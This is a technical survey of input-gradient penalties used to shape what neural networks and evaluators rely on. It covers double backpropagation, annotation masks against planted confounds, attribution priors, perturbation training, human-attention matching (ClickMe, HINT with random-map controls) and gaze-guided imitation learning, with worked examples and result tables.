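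Flake and Pearlmutter tested how much a network can learn from gradient targets alone. They trained a network with ten hidden units on 100 values of the derivative 3cos(3x) + 5cos(10x), but gave it no values of the underlying function, sin(3x) + ½sin(10x). After about 100 iterations, the network matched the derivative very accurately and the function poorly. The poor match to the function is expected because a derivative leaves a constant offset undetermined, but such an offset does not affect gradient ascent. Flake and Pearlmutter also cite the opposite failure in models that other researchers had trained on noisy data from chaotic systems. Those models predicted outputs accurately but gave wrong estimates of quantities that depend on the derivatives.

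### Gradients of the loss, the score and every output

Drucker and Le Cun penalised the gradient of the loss, but an optimiser follows the gradient of the score. With a squared-error loss (E − y)², where y is the correct value, the two are related by

∇<sub>x</sub> loss = 2(E − y)g.

If the score is wrong by 0.5 and has slope 3, the loss gradient has length 3 and the penalty is 9. If the error falls to 0.01 while the slope stays at 3, the penalty falls to 0.0036. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that in a linear model a loss-gradient penalty is zero whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if it relies entirely on a concept its designers wanted it to ignore.

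Penalizing the input gradient of the loss also does little to limit the slope of a reward model that fits its pairwise training choices well. If the model gives probability p to the choice people made, the gradient of its logistic loss with respect to the preferred image is the score's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p). At p = 0.99, the squared penalty is only a ten-thousandth of the score's squared slope. A designer who wants to limit the slope of a well-fitted evaluator or set the direction of its gradient should therefore put the gradient of the score, rather than the gradient of the loss, into the training loss.

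A classifier computes one score per class and then converts the scores to probabilities, so there is also a choice of which output to differentiate. The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. Varga and colleagues compared four penalties on small training sets, with 200 images per class and ten runs for each setting. One penalty multiplies the Jacobian of the class scores by a random vector, which gives a single gradient whose squared length is, on average, proportional to the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

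| Penalised derivative | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.39 | 55.63 | 49.56 |
| Gradient of the loss | 97.89 | 57.45 | 48.72 |
| Jacobian of the probabilities | 97.63 | not reported | not reported |
| Jacobian of the class scores | 97.76 | not reported | not reported |
| Random projection of the class-score Jacobian | 97.79 | 59.24 | 52.49 |

Varga and colleagues argue that penalties on the loss gradient or the probabilities vanish as the classifier becomes confident, so their strength needs careful tuning. On the CIFAR datasets, the researchers could not tune the loss-gradient penalty to match the random projection. The differences are modest, and among the three Jacobian penalties on MNIST, only the difference between the random-projection and probability penalties was statistically significant. On CIFAR-10, a penalty on overconfident predictions, which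 doesn't involve input gradients, reached 58.30% accuracy. These experiments support using gradient penalties to generalise from little data, but accuracy is no evidence of which way the gradients point.

This choice mostly doesn't matter for an evaluator with one score. Its Jacobian has a single row, g, so the full penalty on the score is the squared slope, and a random projection only multiplies that by a random factor.

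### Computing cost

Etmann counts how many times each method applies a layer's weights, forwards or backwards, which is the operation that usually takes most of the time. For a network with ten layers, an ordinary training step needs 19 such operations. Adding a penalty on the loss gradient raises this to only 39, because training already needs the first backward pass. A penalty on some other gradient generally takes 48, though 39 are enough for the gradient of a linear output in a ReLU network. Training on the gradient of a single score therefore takes roughly two to two and a half times as many operations as ordinary training. Penalising the full Jacobian of ten outputs takes 300 operations for the penalty alone, or 219 with a rearrangement that Etmann devised for piecewise-linear networks.

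Flake and Pearlmutter's algorithm gets the exact answer without backpropagating through the backward pass. It computes how fast the score's ordinary weight derivatives change as the input moves in the direction g − a. This works because a mixed derivative is the same in either order. In the tanh example, the score's derivatives with respect to v and w are both zero at x = 0 and grow there at rates of 1.5 and 2 as x increases. These rates are the two mixed derivatives found earlier. The algorithm again takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

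A finite difference is an approximate substitute for double backpropagation. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1, the tanh score rises by 0.298, so its average slope is 2.98. Squaring this slope and applying ordinary backpropagation gives weight derivatives of 8.9 and 11.6, close to the exact 9 and 12. With many features, the second point has to lie along the ascent direction from the first. One ordinary backward pass finds that direction, which can then be held fixed.

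Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, used finite differences to train classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than standard training. Finlay and Oberman say that double backpropagation does not scale to such problems, but Varga and colleagues consider it fast and practical for networks hundreds of layers deep. Etmann's counts support Varga and colleagues on time but give little information about memory. The second backward pass needs stored values from both earlier passes.

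More recently, Fel and colleagues trained language models of up to 32 billion parameters with penalties on how much a score depends on an internal feature. The penalties are not on the input gradient, and some versions contain no gradient, so the result does not settle how much compute double backpropagation needs.

The researchers did find a source of instability in one version, which penalises the product of a feature's strength in an image model and the score's derivative along that feature. The network can reduce this product by relying less on the feature or by changing how it represents the feature. As they let more of the training signal reach the representation, training switched abruptly to changing the representation, and the original detector could no longer detect the feature. Blocking that part of the signal prevented the switch. A loss on the gradient alone doesn't include the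 feature's strength.

### Piecewise-linear activations

A ReLU unit's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the point where the unit switches on, where it doesn't exist. The second backward pass can still compute gradients for the weights, because it uses mixed derivatives with respect to the input and a weight, and these need not be zero. For f(x) = v·ReLU(wx) with v = 2 and w = 1.5, the slope at any positive x is vw = 3, and the penalty's derivatives with respect to v and w are 9 and 12, as before.

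Biases are difficult to train with a gradient penalty. With a bias b = −1.4, the network becomes f(x) = v·ReLU(wx + b). At x = 1 the unit receives 0.1, so it is on and the slope is 3. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and cut the slope to zero, but a very small change in b has no effect on the slope. The derivative of the slope with respect to b is therefore zero, and the penalty gives no signal to move the bias. Etmann proves that this holds for every bias in a ReLU network when the penalty applies to the gradient of a linear output. A penalty on the loss gradient does give the biases a signal, through the factor E − y, but this signal fades as the fit improves.

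The slope also jumps whenever a changing weight switches a unit on or off, which could make training unstable. Etmann fitted a small ReLU network to a sine curve and found such jumps in the penalty for a single input. Averaging over a batch of 256 inputs made the penalty almost smooth, which he suggests is why these methods work in practice. But averaging does not solve the problem with biases. Moving a bias changes how many inputs switch the unit on, and therefore the average slope, but the computed derivative is still zero because it is zero for each input.

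A finite difference can detect a switch that the exact gradient misses. With b = −1.5, the unit is off at x = 0.95 and the slope there is zero, so a penalty on the exact gradient is also zero. At x = 1.05 the unit is on and the score is 0.15, so the average slope between the two points is 1.5, and its derivative with respect to the bias is non-zero. Finlay and Oberman warn that a ReLU network's loss can rise rapidly very close to an input where its gradient is small. The same problem affects the input gradient's direction, which can change completely when a unit switches.

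## Penalising sensitivity to features that people mark as irrelevant

People often know that part of an input should have no effect on a score, even when they can't say what the score should be. A coloured patch stuck beside a mole, for instance, is not evidence about cancer. An annotation mask records this knowledge as a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature that should not matter in that example. Ross and colleagues train a classifier to have a small input gradient wherever the mask contains a 1. Their loss is

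−Σ<sub>n,k</sub> y<sub>nk</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub> + λ₁ Σ<sub>n,d</sub> (A<sub>nd</sub> ∂/∂x<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log ŷ<sub>nk</sub>)² + λ₂ Σ<sub>i</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²

where n counts the training examples, k the classes and d the features. The opening sum is the ordinary classification loss, in which y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The λ₁ term uses the mask A to select derivatives, squares them and adds them up. The λ₂ term is ordinary weight decay. Training on the λ₁ term needs double backpropagation.

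Penalties on the gradient of the loss fade as the fit improves, but the λ₁ term avoids this by summing over classes. With two classes, let p be the predicted probability of one of them and g the input gradient of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The full gradient of the sum over classes is then (1 − 2p)g. The squared penalty keeps 96% of its full strength at p = 0.99, but it vanishes at p = 0.5, on the decision boundary.

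Ross and colleagues penalise gradients on irrelevant features rather than reward large gradients on relevant ones, because the right gradient for an irrelevant feature is known to be zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, and in many models they should be small far from the decision boundary. The mask marking irrelevant features can differ from example to example, since a feature may matter only in some contexts. The penalty is soft, so a network can still use a feature that someone marked by mistake if it helps enough in predicting the labels.

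A mask of zeros switches the penalty off, and a mask of ones applies it to the whole gradient, which reduces the method to Drucker and Le Cun's slope control.

A full mask and a partial one can select different evaluators. Suppose the intended objective is 2x₁, and a second feature x₂ equals x₁ in all the training data. Every score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 2 then fits perfectly. Among these, a light penalty on the whole gradient selects the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), which have the smallest slope, 1.41, and a directional error of 45°. A light penalty on sensitivity to x₂ alone selects (2, 0), which has a slope of 2 and no directional error. A slope bound of 1.5 would exclude this second evaluator, even though it is the correct one.

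### Three datasets with a planted confound

A confound is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold later. Ross and colleagues planted confounds in three datasets and trained small networks with two hidden layers.

Decoy MNIST adds a grey 4 × 4 square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y, so the shade identifies the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. On plain digits, a network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. With the squares added, the same network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in testing. Marking the squares as irrelevant returned test accuracy to the level for plain digits.

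Iris-Cancer joins four measurements of an iris flower to thirty measurements of a breast tumour, pairing the classes so that either set predicts the label. The dataset has only 100 examples. A network trained without any features marked as irrelevant averaged 92% test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test set. Networks trained with those four measurements marked as irrelevant had almost exactly the same accuracy whether or not the test set included them.

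The third task uses images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels, which a network can classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours, while neither is true of the other class. Without annotations, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the other rule, but this took around 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of them. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

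A good mask can also reduce the number of training examples needed. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking the corners instead lowered accuracy when data were scarce, perhaps because the other rule is harder to learn.

These experiments show that the penalty can change which features a network relies on. However, the researchers knew exactly where each confound was. They measured accuracy after a change in the data and did not follow the corrected gradient to improve an input, so the evidence that it would guide an optimiser better is indirect.

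### Choosing the penalty weight

Designers usually choose a penalty weight by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. This doesn't work if the validation data share the confound. The network had a higher training accuracy when it relied on the grey squares than it had on plain digits, so a network that relies on them would presumably also do best on validation images with informative squares, and the designer would choose a λ₁ of zero.

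*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on its squared weights. A spurious feature that correlates with a real one helps to predict labels from the same source. Given enough data, the penalty strength with the lowest error on data from that source leaves some reliance on the spurious feature. That strength also lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the reliance. A linear model's squared weights sum to its squared slope, so in this range, penalising the slope more strongly increases the reliance that a mask would remove.

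Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the mask penalty are about equal in size. In their test, values in this region also gave the highest accuracy on data without the confound, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the labels had little effect and the network did no better than guessing. This is a rule of thumb from small networks, and anyone who applies it elsewhere still needs some unconfounded data to check the result.

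### Finding other rules without a mask

Sometimes nobody knows what to mark. Ross and colleagues then build the masks from the network's own gradients:

1. Train a network with no mask.
2. In each training example, mark every feature whose derivative is at least 67% as large as the largest one, ignoring signs.
3. Train a new network with those features marked.
4. Add the features that the new network relies on to the mask, and repeat until accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing.

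The result is a series of networks that classify for different reasons, and a domain expert chooses among them. On the coloured images, the first two networks learned the two rules and the third performed at chance. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the accuracy for plain digits, although some later networks used the grey squares again. On a collection of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high but test accuracy was unstable.

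The procedure fails when the first network relies on all the features at once. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature alone separates the classes, but the network learns a diagonal boundary with large derivatives in both. The mask therefore covers both features immediately, and the next network's penalty only limits its overall slope. Ross's remedy is to train several networks together and penalise the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which produced one network for each feature in this example. Unlike the mask penalty, this penalty doesn't shrink when a network flattens its score.

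### What a mask leaves undetermined

The square in Decoy MNIST covers 16 of 784 pixels, so a mask over it sets a target for about 2% of the gradient's entries. The penalty squares each of these entries, so it is the same for a gradient g and for −g. The labels have to determine the gradient's sign and its unmasked entries.

If the intended objective V does ignore the marked features, its gradient h is zero there, so the marked entries of the evaluator's gradient g add nothing to the dot product g·h. Setting those entries to zero removes wasted movement without changing the first-order effect of a plain gradient step on V. With h = (2, 1, 0) and the third feature marked, deleting the last entry of g = (3, −1, 4) reduces the directional error from 64° to 45°. But if g = (−3, 1, 4), the same deletion increases the error from 116° to 135°, and an optimiser that takes steps of fixed length then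 moves further in the wrong direction on each step.

Training with a mask can change the gradient's remaining entries as well as delete the masked ones, because the model then has to predict the labels from the remaining features. In the earlier example, this raised the weight on x₁ from 1 to 2. Whether such changes are correct depends on the training data. Ross and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, letting people specify whether a feature should count for or against a class, but their experiments use only masks.

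### Steps between the training points

The penalty acts only at training examples, and a zero derivative there does not mean that the score ignores the feature. Let r be a relevant feature and m a marked one that is always either 0 or 1 in the training data, and consider the score

E = r + 1/(1 + e<sup>−20(m − 0.5)</sup>).

The derivative with respect to m is about 0.0009 at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is negligible. Yet changing m from 0 to 1 raises the score by almost 1, as much as raising r by 1 does. Most of the rise happens in a steep step around m = 0.5, where there are no data. At m = 0.4, the derivative with respect to m is 2.1, more than twice the derivative with respect to r, so an optimiser following the gradient there would mostly change a feature that the evaluator was supposed to ignore.

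Bounding the curvature by β limits the problem. If the score's derivatives with respect to the marked features are zero at a training example, moving those features by a distance t changes the score by at most βt²/2. With β = 0.2 and t = 1, the change is at most 0.1. The curvature of the step above reaches about 38, so for the same t the bound allows a change of 19, which is too large to be useful.

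In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) produced the problem in a network trained to classify points in a plane, with the vertical coordinate marked as irrelevant. The decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved between the points, so the vertical coordinate still affected the predictions. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. In their theorem about Gaussian processes, a family of smooth random functions, zero derivatives at the training points ensure insensitivity elsewhere only if the functions are very smooth. Its statement leaves implicit some factors that depend on the labels and vanish when every label is zero, so the theorem explains how the penalty can fail without proving that it must.

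The original Decoy MNIST network evidently avoided this failure. Its output could have changed in steps between the ten shades of grey, but the random shades used in testing would then have caused errors. A direction penalty may therefore generalise well in practice, but designers also need some control of smoothness to guarantee that it does.

### Penalties on other attributions

An attribution measures how much a feature or group of features contributes to a score. The input gradient is the simplest kind. An attribution prior is a loss term that expresses what people expect attributions to look like, and a mask is one example.

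*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduces an attribution method called expected gradients. It picks a random point on the straight line between the input and another example, multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two examples, and averages over many draws. Between m = 0 and m = 1 in the score above, this average equals the full rise of almost 1, so a penalty on it can detect the step. A very narrow step makes the estimate noisy, since few draws land on it. The paper also reports gains from priors other than masks. One of these, for mortality prediction, favours relying on few features and helps when training data are limited.

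*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduces CDEP, which penalises a different attribution. As an input passes through the layers, CDEP tracks the contribution of a chosen group of features separately from that of everything else. At the end, the two contributions add up to the class score, and CDEP penalises the group's share. The method requires no second derivatives and can cover interactions between features. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over thirty runs.

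| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 31.0 |

In ColorMNIST, every digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in testing. A pixel mask cannot isolate the colour, because the same pixels also form the digit. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape. This raised accuracy to 31%, compared with 10% for guessing. Penalising expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image.

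A change of colour moves many pixels together, so no single pixel represents it. If designers can write its direction in pixel space as a vector v, they can penalise (g·v)², where g is the evaluator's gradient. A mask is the special case in which each v changes one feature. For the gradient (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), removing the component along v leaves (1, −1). Both features still affect the evaluator's output, but the second now affects it in the opposite direction.

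Rieger and colleagues altered movie reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones, which affected about 2% of the training data. On test sentences containing these words, CDEP raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%. The misleading words were easy to list here, but in criminal records, features such as age also carry information about race. As a result, a network that predicted reoffending without seeing defendants' race still wrongly recommended jail for 44% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white ones.

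CDEP also fails to ensure small derivatives on the marked features, which an evaluator needs if people intend to optimise it by gradient ascent. CDEP penalises contributions to the score, and a feature with value 0 contributes nothing to a linear score, whatever its weight. If the weight is 3, CDEP applies no penalty, but an optimiser would start increasing that feature at once.

The evidence from medical images is mixed. In a collection of about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, roughly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch beside the lesion and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger and colleagues tested their networks on images without patches, using AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, while the gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75. However, they had to train with small batches when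 using the gradient penalty because it needed so much memory, and they could not tune it widely. Deleting the training images with patches gave 0.88, almost as good as CDEP. The networks with and without the penalty both learned to use a second confound that nobody had marked, the rulers that doctors tend to place beside suspicious lesions.

Heo and colleagues reached a different result on the same collection, using a smaller network with no pretraining. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on the group of images that the network classified least accurately from 55.9% to 60.2%, and CDEP raised it to 60.9%. The gradient penalty's result varied by about 7 points across three runs, so their experiment doesn't establish which method is better.

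### Corrections by experts in plant science

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have an expert correct the model's reasons during training. The system shows the expert a prediction and a picture of the features it was based on. If the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong, the expert marks the features the model should not have used, and training continues with that correction.

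Their main test was to recognise a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves from images that record many wavelengths of light. A network reached 99% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious, and it turned out to rely on the nutrient gel under the leaves. Correction lowered accuracy on ordinary test images to 95%, as one would expect if the gel differed between healthy and diseased samples. The researchers also tested both networks on images whose background they had replaced with the average colour of the training images. The corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%, no better than guessing. The benefit was smaller when they used the average colour of the background alone, with the corrected network scoring 87% and the original 81%.

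The experiment applied the penalty to the network's final convolutional layer, a coarse grid of learned features that roughly keeps the layout of the image. This suits annotators, who think in regions, but it controls the input gradient only loosely. Each cell responds to a wide area of pixels, so a cell over the leaf can still respond to the gel around it, and the input gradient could remain large on the background even if the penalty were zero.

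Schramowski and colleagues also tried correcting a network with extra data. Their training images showed clothing with decoy squares, and they added copies of each image with the decoy pixels randomised and the label unchanged. One copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same as a penalty on the input gradient. This method also works for models that have no gradient.

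### Perturbing the marked features

Heo and colleagues build on the same idea by changing the marked features during training and requiring the network to keep giving the right answer. This exposes steps between training points. They compared adding random noise, searching for the change that harms the prediction most, and calculating bounds on the class scores over every allowed change. The table gives percentage accuracy on the group of test images with the lowest accuracy, and training time on the skin images relative to ordinary training.

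| Training method | Harder Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | not reported |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| Calculated bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

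In their version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half of the image and randomly swaps places with the digit. They made the task harder because all the methods did equally well on the original. A penalty on integrated gradients, an attribution closely related to expected gradients, reached only 17.6% on this task, so its ability in principle to detect steps helped little. The validation images, like the test images, had misleading decoys, so the researchers could tune every method on data without the training confound. A designer whose validation data share the confound could not count on results this good.

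The combined methods gained so much on this task because the gradient penalty and the perturbations fail in different ways. Heo and colleagues measured the gradient's length on the decoy half of the training images and divided it by the length on the digit half. Under the gradient penalty, the typical length on the decoy half was 0.0023, but the ratio was 0.26, so the gradient pointed about 15° away from the digit's pixels. With calculated bounds, the length was 6.7 and the ratio was 0.05, or about 3°. The gradient penalty had flattened the score with respect to the digit's pixels as well as the decoy's. Scaling down a score also reduces its mask penalty, so part of an apparent correction to the gradient's direction can come from a smaller slope.

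Perturbations work poorly when many marked features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with D marked features that equal the label and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds noise of variance 1 to each marked feature, and the fitted weight on the relevant feature is then K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for ten marked features and about 0.01 for a thousand, because averaging a thousand noisy copies of the label cancels the noise. Half an image contains hundreds of such pixels, which may be why random noise did so badly on the harder Decoy MNIST.

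Even the stronger methods apparently left the networks partly dependent on the patches that the masks had marked as irrelevant. When Heo and colleagues painted over these patches in the benign skin images, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with the worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% with the calculated bounds, though both results varied widely between runs. With bounds and the gradient penalty together, it fell from 99.6% to 82.5%.

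## Matching saliency maps to human attention

A map of human attention shows how much people rely on each part of an image, so it can provide a target for the whole saliency map, whereas an annotation mask marks only the features that should have no effect on a score. Several training methods reward a network when its saliency map resembles the human one. The human maps show where people looked or clicked, but not whether a pixel should become lighter or darker.

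### Collecting maps with a game

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, collected nearly half a million maps through an online game called ClickMe. A player saw a photograph with the name of its category and painted over the parts most useful for recognising the object. A neural network then classified the object from only the painted areas, with each brush mark enlarged from 14 × 14 to 21 × 21 pixels. Players earned more points the sooner it was correct. 47% of rounds reached the seven-second limit, but the researchers kept those maps too. The 1,235 players annotated 196,499 ImageNet photographs. They usually painted the faces of animals, and parts such as the wheels and cockpits of vehicles.

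To check that people really use these regions, the researchers gave 120 other people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Accuracy reached its maximum when 40% of the ClickMe features were visible, which was 6% of the pixels. A second group saw features chosen from Salicon, a set of maps that record where people point a mouse while viewing pictures with no task. That group's accuracy did not reach its maximum until the whole picture was visible. The regions people look at therefore differ from the regions they need to see, and a training method depends on which of these its maps record.

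Linsley and colleagues first used the maps to train an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's internal signals at each location. The error rate on held-out images fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. More detailed maps worked better than plain boxes around the objects. However, this training acts on attention inside the network and changes the input gradient only as a by-product.

### Harmonization

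Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the ClickMe maps to the gradient itself. They first measured how well 84 existing image classifiers agreed with people. For each image, they computed the rank correlation between the network's saliency map and the average human map, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

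The highest agreement any network reached was 38%. Beyond a certain accuracy, agreement fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate network, at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%. As a control, the researchers used the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is mostly a blob in the middle, as the prediction for every image. Only half of the 84 networks did better than this average.

Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the ordinary classification loss:

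λ₁ Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖z(P<sub>i</sub>(g))⁺ − z(P<sub>i</sub>(M))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>²

Here g is the network's saliency map, M is the human map and θ are the network's weights. The calculation has three steps.

1. P<sub>i</sub> repeatedly blurs and shrinks both maps, giving versions at several levels of detail. Players painted with a broad brush, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would mostly penalise noise.
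2. The function z subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
3. The superscript plus keeps the positive values and sets the rest to zero, which restricts the comparison to the most important regions.

A saliency map of four pixels, (8, 2, 2, 0), has a mean and standard deviation of 3, so z gives (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1), and the positive part is (1.67, 0, 0, 0). A human map of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0) gives the same result, so the loss is zero. Fel and colleagues chose this normalisation to avoid problems in large-scale training, but it also makes the loss independent of slope. A network can lower a mask penalty by flattening its whole score, but doing so doesn't lower the harmonization loss.

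The researchers trained four networks on all of ImageNet and applied the new term only to images with human maps. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, went from 28.7% agreement to 72.6%, and its classification accuracy rose by 4%. Two older networks improved similarly, while a fourth gained agreement but almost no accuracy. The agreement figures look higher than the underlying correlations. Multiplying by 0.66 gives a rank correlation of about 0.48 for the harmonized transformer. (Some slope-bounded networks agree with people more closely still.)

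Fel and colleagues trained the two older networks with their recipe but without human maps, and the networks matched their published accuracy. The recipe therefore does not explain those networks' gains. The researchers did not run this check on the transformer, which showed the most striking result.

### Visual question answering and the random-map control

A network for visual question answering receives a picture and a question about it. Many such networks learn to answer mostly from the question, for instance by calling all bananas yellow. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to correct this with attention maps from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. The maps covered about 6% of the dataset. HINT, short for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning, works on candidate regions that an object detector has already found:

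1. Compute each region's human importance, which is the average attention inside it divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75.
2. Compute the network's importance for the region by differentiating the correct answer's score with respect to each of the region's features and adding up the derivatives, signs included.
3. Find every pair of regions that people and the network rank in opposite orders, and add the absolute difference between their network importances to the loss.
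4. Update the weights by double backpropagation, with the ordinary answer loss included.

The main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between the training and test questions. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7%. The gain was largest on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions about numbers and rose by about three points on all other questions. On the standard dataset, VQAv2, accuracy rose by half a point.

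Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights gave 39.4%, no improvement. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers need not use what the attention selects. When they hid regions one at a time, the change in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient-based importances but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether better-placed gradients explained HINT's improved answers by repeating the experiment with maps that should not have helped. One set inverted the human importance scores, so that training favoured the irrelevant regions. A second set was random but fixed, and a third was redrawn at random on every pass through the data. They also tested SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), a related method that penalises the network when an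 unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Maps used in training | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQAv2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 64.4 |
| Human | 49.1 | 48.2 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 49.2 | 48.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 49.1 | 48.1 | 72.0 | 59.5 |
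| Random, redrawn | 49.2 | 48.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

The inverted and random maps raised test accuracy by the same amount as the human maps, to within 0.2 points. The differences were not statistically significant, and networks trained with different maps mostly got the same questions right. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra loss works by damaging the fit to the training data, so that the network partly loses what it learned about which answers are common for each type of question. This raises accuracy on VQA-CP, because those answers are no longer common in the test set, but lowers it on datasets such as VQAv2, where they still are. To confirm this, they dropped the maps and trained the network to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the data, alongside its normal training. The resulting network reached 48.9% accuracy.

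When the random maps are redrawn, HINT's loss contains no direction to learn. Suppose two regions have importances a and b. A fresh random ranking disagrees with the network half the time, so the average loss for this pair is |a − b|/2, whichever region is larger. This penalizes differences in sensitivity, and the network can reduce the penalty by making the score flatter. HINT was meant to redirect the gradient, but it produced its whole test gain in this version, which could only control the gradient's size.

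Training with human maps did have some effect on the gradients. The region with the most influence on a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions more often than after training with the other maps, but it was still outside the top three for 70% of HINT's correct answers. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a similarly weak effect, with the rank correlation between network and human importances rising from −0.09 to 0.18. On VQAv2, human maps also beat random ones by almost two points under HINT, though not under SCR.

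*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends these methods, arguing that the tests include many questions for which the network never receives the relevant visual information, and that the training data have the same fault. In one dataset, matching objects to questions by position marked an average of 5.4 objects as relevant, compared with 2.6 when matching by meaning, so over half of the marked objects were irrelevant. This could explain why human maps did no better than noise, but the original accuracy gain still isn't evidence of better gradients, since noise produced it too.

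The control's implications for harmonization are less clear. ImageNet's test images resemble its training images, so forgetting the common answers can't explain a gain in accuracy there, but some other regularising effect could. Giving each photograph the human map of a different one would test this, but Fel and colleagues did not include that comparison. The earlier result that detailed ClickMe maps beat plain boxes is some evidence that the content of the maps matters, although it comes from training attention rather than gradients.

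### Gaze in imitation and reinforcement learning

A program that learns to drive from recordings may learn to brake whenever the brake light on the dashboard is lit, because braking and the light always occur together in the data. Researchers call this causal confusion. A human driver watches the traffic light instead, and an eye tracker can record the driver's gaze with no extra work from the driver.

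*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. It turned each moment's gaze into a soft-edged map, with fainter spots for where the player had just looked and was about to look. Its loss penalises the squared difference between this map and the absolute activations of the network's last convolutional layer, averaged over channels. The table gives the average percentage improvement over ordinary imitation across 15 games. In the confounded games, the training images also showed the player's previous action.

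| Method | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL (adds the gaze map to the input) | −11.8 | −1.4 |
| GRIL (predicts gaze as a second output) | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| GMD (switches off units away from the gaze) | 9.6 | 17.9 |
| OREO (hides random objects, no gaze) | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| GMD and GABRIL | 22.7 | 32.7 |

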